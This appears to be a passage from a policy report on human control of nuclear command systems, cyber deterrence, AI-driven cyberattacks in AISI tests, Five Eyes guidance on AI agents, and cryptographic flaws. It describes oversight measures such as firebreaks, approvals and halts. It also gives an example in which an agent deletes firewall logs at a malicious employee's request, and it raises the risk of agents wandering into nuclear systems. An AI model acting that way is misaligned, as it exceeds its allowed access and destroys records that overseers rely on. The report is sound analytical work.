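| United States, China | Leaders' statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| China | White paper, November 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| India | Statement at a UN-backed disarmament forum, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons |
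| United States | National report, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions, "in all cases" |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | Human judgment plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field |

Pakistan has also supported the principle and urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse it.

Presidents Biden and Xi made the 2024 statement in Lima on 16 November. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) notes that it echoed the American, British and French paper of 2022. However, it covers much less than that paper. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that it concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command and control. A president who relied on an AI warning and then chose from a list ranked by AI would still have made that decision.

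The 2022 wording also covers that advice because it includes the word "informing", but an officer might comply either by checking each warning against the original sensor data or by merely forwarding it. The cadet and Israeli experiments suggest that how well people check advice depends on who they are and what they can see.

The wording of these pledges leaves room for argument about what counts as human control. In Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, the president would have chosen every response in advance, perhaps two years earlier, and a government could argue that this satisfied the US-China statement. The mode would be much harder to reconcile with the American promise of May 2026, which requires a person in the loop when forces carry out the decision. Perimeter's bunker crew might also count as human control under some of the looser pledges.

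More exact language will be difficult to negotiate. In December 2024, Russia objected to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. Vague language may preserve a little deterrence, since a rival that doubts the promise will still suspect that a machine could respond. But the same doubt could make that rival fear an accidental launch.

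### Can the principle become a working safeguard?

Several groups tried to make the pledges more concrete in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements between states must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Kimball recommends that the major nuclear powers make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control and hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automated barriers that would stop AI from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation.

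A firebreak might prevent software that analyses warning data from sending anything to the network that carries launch orders, so a person would have to enter any order separately. It would lower the chance of a mistaken launch without making retaliation less likely, as long as it blocked only the software. If it could also block a president's order, an attacker might try to trigger it.

Kimball also wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give a president more time to question an AI assessment.

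The September 2026 proposal by American and Chinese security experts would go beyond launch decisions. According to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026), it builds on the Lima statement and addresses the risk that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave either government only minutes to work out what had happened. Messmer suggests extending the Lima pledge to every nuclear-armed state, through individual declarations if a joint one is impossible.

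At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of all weapons. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of agreement between the United States and China. It says that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow launch by algorithm, though they have not formally renounced it. It also argues that fast progress in AI need not make an agreement obsolete, because armed forces take years to absorb new technology.

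The United States, Britain and France could start among themselves, since they already share the 2022 wording. For example, they could extend the earlier idea of naming the sensor behind each report by also naming the officer who checked any AI assessment that reaches a leader. This would standardise how advice is handled before a decision, which the existing pledges mostly leave undefined.

### Retaliation after an attack and coercion before one

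Human control weakens deterrence little when the threat is to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country. Under the deterrence inequality, an attacker who would gain 10 from attacking and lose 10,000 from retaliation is deterred by about a 0.1% chance of a response. A leader who might hesitate can therefore still deter an attack, as long as the weapons and someone with authority to use them survive. O'Brien notes that governments can protect both without automation, by using mobile command posts or by giving submarine crews a letter of last resort, which contains a leader's sealed instructions for use after a devastating attack.

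Credibility is a bigger problem when a state threatens to use nuclear weapons before anyone has used them against it. An invader might do this to keep what it has seized, and a defender might do it to protect an ally. Automation could add the most credibility to these threats, but an error would also do the most harm, because it would start a nuclear war that might otherwise never have happened.

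By Schelling's watchdog algebra, the chance that a threat is carried out by mistake must stay below 1/(1 + Y), where Y is the harm to the defender from carrying it out, relative to the value of successful deterrence. If Y is 999, the limit is 0.1%. In the earlier 30-day example, the chance is 0.003% if the two algorithms' errors are independent, well below the limit, but 0.3% if they share one false alarm in ten. Without data from real attacks, no government can be sure which of these cases applies to its own algorithms.

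Giving up automated launch therefore looks like a small sacrifice for NATO. The alliance would lose almost no ability to retaliate, and it can make its promise to defend Estonia more believable with troops and air defences, which are much less dangerous if something goes wrong. An invader has fewer substitutes for automated launch, so a ban that both sides kept might reduce the invader's leverage more than the defender's. But NATO could not easily verify that Russia was keeping the ban. Allies could at least agree in advance on what evidence would convince them that an automated threat was real, so that a bluff would not divide them during a crisis.

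## Are cyber operations different?

Cyber operations use computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage an opponent's systems. They are harder to deter than physical attacks because the defender may not know who attacked and often can't reveal what it would use to respond.

### Why deterrence is harder in cyberspace

In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its makers had planted false clues that pointed to North Korea, but Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence.

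Allies have to identify an attacker before they can respond, which lowers r, the attacker's estimate of the probability of a response. If the attacker thinks the allies have a 50% chance of identifying it and would then respond 30% of the time, r is 0.15, below the threshold of 0.2 in the earlier example. If it thinks the chance of identification is 80%, r rises to 0.24, which is enough to deter it even though the allies are no more willing to respond.

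Identifying the attacker also takes time. On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled satellite modems in Ukraine and across Europe. The European Union, Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia on 10 May, 75 days later. They may have known much sooner, but a joint accusation requires evidence that governments are willing to share.

A government can parade a missile without making it less useful, but an opponent who sees a cyber weapon demonstrated may find and repair the flaw it exploits. Governments therefore tend to keep their best cyber weapons secret, and weapons kept secret can't do much to deter opponents.

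Espionage can also look like preparation for an attack, because an intruder needs much the same access to copy files as to destroy them. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2016) that states sometimes break into rivals' networks to learn what attacks are coming. A rival that discovers the intrusion can't easily tell that the motive was defensive.

### Persistent engagement

Persistent engagement is the policy of contesting opponents in cyberspace continuously, instead of waiting for an attack and threatening to punish it. US Cyber Command, which runs American military cyber operations, adopted it in 2018. Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett had argued a year earlier in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* that rivals in constant contact will keep probing no matter what the defender threatens.

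American teams visit partner countries by invitation to search their networks for intruders. They may then publish samples of the malware so that others can block it. The policy works mostly by reducing what the attacker gains. If an intrusion is worth 10 to a spy who stays for a year, and its value builds up evenly, evicting the spy after three months cuts the gain to 2.5. With a loss of 40, the r needed to deter falls from 0.2 to about 0.06.

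The contest often takes place on allies' networks, which is a drawback for them. When the United States attacked the Islamic State's online propaganda in 2016, some of the material was on servers in other countries, and American officials argued over whether to warn those governments first. Max Smeets, a scholar of cyber conflict, has proposed that allies agree in advance on when one of them may operate on another's networks.

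### Do people treat cyberattacks as less serious?

Constant contact is less dangerous because people seem reluctant to answer every intrusion with military force. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to attacks that did similar damage by different means. Respondents were considerably less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear one.

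The participants were members of the public reacting to hypothetical attacks, and the study involved neither AI nor allied procedures. Schneider saw a similar pattern in US government wargames between 2011 and 2016, where officials rarely escalated in response to cyberattacks.

This restraint helps crisis stability but weakens deterrence. If the allies identify the attacker 80% of the time but respond in only 20% of those cases, r falls back to 0.16. An attacker could also choose a cyberattack over a missile because it expects a milder response.

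### How NATO uses its members' cyber weapons

NATO has no offensive cyber weapons of its own. At their 2018 summit in Brussels, members agreed on how to use "sovereign cyber effects, provided voluntarily by Allies". For example, a NATO commander might ask members to disable a rival's air-defence network for two hours. A willing member would carry out the operation with its own tools, under its own law and command, and report the result without having to tell the commander how the operation worked.

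A common procedure can cover the steps around an operation without revealing the methods:

| Step | What allies can agree on | What each ally can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | How confident they must be and who makes the accusation | Its spies and technical sources |
| Approval | Who may request an effect, who must consent and how quickly | The tool and how it gets in |
| Deconfliction | A check for other allies' operations on the same network | Its full list of networks entered |
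| Stopping an operation | Who may call a halt and when the effects must end | The command that stops the tool |

For attribution, as with missile warnings, allies should count independent findings, not the governments that endorse them.

Deconfliction means keeping allies' operations from interfering with each other. One ally may have spent years spying on a network that another is about to disable. With a technique called private set intersection, two allies could learn which networks appear on both their lists without revealing the rest. Each ally would still learn something about the other's spying from a match, so governments might accept the check only for planned attacks.

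Stopping a cyber operation is hard because software can spread beyond its target. In 2017, Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware in Ukraine. It reached companies around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. A halt command may never reach a copy on a disconnected computer, so allies could require every tool to switch itself off after a set date.

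NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could lead members to invoke Article 5, and since 2021 that several smaller attacks might together count as an armed attack. It has published no exact threshold, so allies could disagree over whether a particular series of attacks qualifies.

### AI makes attacks faster

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published results from its hardest simulated company network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, although the designers had not deliberately left a way in. An older OpenAI model failed every time. AISI had reported only in April that a model had finished a much easier test network for the first time, in 3 of 10 attempts.

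*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. The five hours in the headline probably describes an unusually fast run. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

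The test made the attack easier in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended. The network had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was also small and unlike most real company networks, let alone military ones. But Zorz notes that a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the models' results.

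Shorter attacks matter most for the approval of defensive actions. If an ally needed 12 hours to get permission to cut an infected network off from the alliance, and detected each intrusion halfway through, permission would arrive more than 9 hours before the end of a 42.6-hour attack but about 4 hours after the end of a 15.4-hour attack.

Allies could delegate authority in advance for steps that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a server that nothing urgent depends on. Retaliation is less urgent. A hasty counterattack can't stop an intruder who has already copied the files, and the allies may still be working out who the intruder was. Speeding up approval for both equally would add risk for little benefit.

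Allies will also need to review their time limits often. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long it takes a human expert. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of task leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year, and newer models have already exceeded the projection.

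### The Five Eyes guidance on AI agents

Defenders can also use AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks without constant human direction. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, published joint advice on using them safely. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is one of the clearest public examples of allies agreeing on procedures for AI, though it is general advice for governments and companies and does not bind military operations.

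The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. A person should approve any action that has a high impact or where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. When an agent is uncertain, it should stop and refer the problem to a person.

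One example in the guidance shows why permissions matter as much as approvals. An organisation lets an agent install software updates and gives it broad access to company devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting records that could have exposed an intruder. If the agent had lacked permission to change the logs, the request would have failed no matter who made it.

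The rule that agents stop when uncertain could also help an attacker. An attacker who can confuse the agents can halt the defence and flood human reviewers with questions. Suppose a team can review 20 cases an hour and an attacker generates 200. If the team picks cases at random, a real emergency has a 10% chance of being reviewed in the first hour. Allies would need a way to prioritise cases, and a few safe actions that agents could still take while waiting for review.

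The guidance acknowledges that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. It suggests that several agents approve moderately risky actions and that a human also approve the riskiest ones. But the agents' errors may overlap, as with other AI models. The guidance gives no measurements of how well its recommendations work.

In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for monitoring, activity logs and a way to halt agents. If allies adopted these measures in the same form, an Australian officer could read a British agent's log and know how to ask for a halt. Each country could still keep its agents' defensive techniques secret.

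### One cryptographic standard, many users

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Allies need common standards for it because two computers can communicate securely only if they support the same method. But a weakness in a standard can cause the same failure for everyone who uses it.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that each company's tests of unreleased models had turned up flaws in some cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, they have been there from the start. The companies reported them to the US government and are withholding the methods.

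The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses don't affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The centre's chief technology officer did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses and called the threat "the domain of national security".

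That phrase is less reassuring to allies than to bank customers, because a hostile government that could read allied messages might learn which members were unwilling to fight or where the secret threshold for a response lay. None of the public statements identifies the algorithms or indicates that any government has read such messages.

Old messages are at risk as well as new ones. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, and they could decrypt these later. The mathematician Michele Mosca summarised the problem in a simple inequality. Let x be the number of years a secret must last, y the years needed to replace the old cryptography, and z the years until someone can break it. Some secrets will leak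 if

x + y > z.

For example, if an alliance's response plans must stay secret for 10 years, replacing the encryption takes 3 years and an enemy can break the old encryption 8 years from now, then the enemy could read a plan sent just before the changeover for the last 5 years of its secrecy period. Cutting the replacement time to one year would still leave 3 years of exposure.

#### A coordinated replacement

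Common standards also make it easier to respond. On 2 December the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The British agency had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so the two governments could issue similar advice within a day without publishing the weakness. Users could switch to standards that already existed.

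Much of the work had begun earlier. Martin reports that quantum-resistant encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an American order had brought the federal deadline for completing the switch forward from 2035 to 2030. New national security purchases must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January. Britain kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI brought their deadlines forward to the first half of 2027.

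An alliance gets the full benefit of the new method only when every member has switched to it. If four of 32 allies have not, only 378 of the 496 pairs of allies, or 76%, can use it. The other allies must either keep using the old method with those four or cut them off, possibly during a crisis. Some equipment can't be updated, so allies would have to replace it.

The new standards could also have weaknesses. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research on two of the main post-quantum standards. Otto reports that Anthropic found no practical way to break them but became "somewhat less confident" in their mathematics over the long run. If all allies moved to one new method, they would again depend on the same mathematics. They could reduce that risk by buying equipment that lets them change methods quickly and by agreeing on a backup based on different mathematics.

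The case is good evidence that a shared standard can spread both a weakness and its fix, but it does not show how quickly allies could replace an AI system. Cryptographic standards are precise, and engineers can test whether two products follow them correctly, but allies would have to repeat all their testing for a replacement AI model.

### Intrusions into nuclear systems

Misreading an intrusion is most dangerous when the system serves both conventional and nuclear forces. American early-warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so an enemy in a regional war has a reason to break into their networks. James Acton warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020) that the victim might mistake even spying on such a system for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Under American nuclear policy in 2018, an attack on warning systems could lead to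 a nuclear response.

An ordinary fault can raise the same fear. In October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for almost an hour. Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked* (2017) that the cause was a badly installed circuit card, but that the incident raised the question of whether a hacker could have cut the link. During a crisis with Russia, an hour of uncertainty could have been much more dangerous. A fail-safe review should therefore check how quickly crews can tell a fault from an attack.

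The best experimental evidence on nuclear hacking is partly reassuring. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran a crisis wargame with 580 players. Some teams had a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system, and some learned that their own was vulnerable. Fear of being hacked did not make players rush to use nuclear weapons, but it encouraged some to pre-delegate or automate launch. Confidence in their own hacking tools led players to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. The players were not allies following a common procedure. The scenario supplied the hacking tools, so the game did not test whether such tools would work.

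Allies could lower the risk of discovery by coordinating their spying. If five allies break into the same Russian warning network, and each intrusion has an independent 10% chance of being discovered in a year, Russia has a 41% chance of discovering at least one. If one ally broke in and shared what it learned, the chance would be 10%. Governments guard such intelligence closely, so a more realistic first step may be a common rule that only a national leader can approve an intrusion into a system that might have a nuclear role.

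AI agents would make that rule harder to follow. An agent exploring a conventional military network could cross into a nuclear warning system before its operator noticed. The Five Eyes guidance recommends giving agents explicit lists of forbidden actions, but operators can't forbid entry to a system if they don't know what it does. A rival could list its nuclear systems and ask others to keep out, but an attacker could use that list to choose targets.
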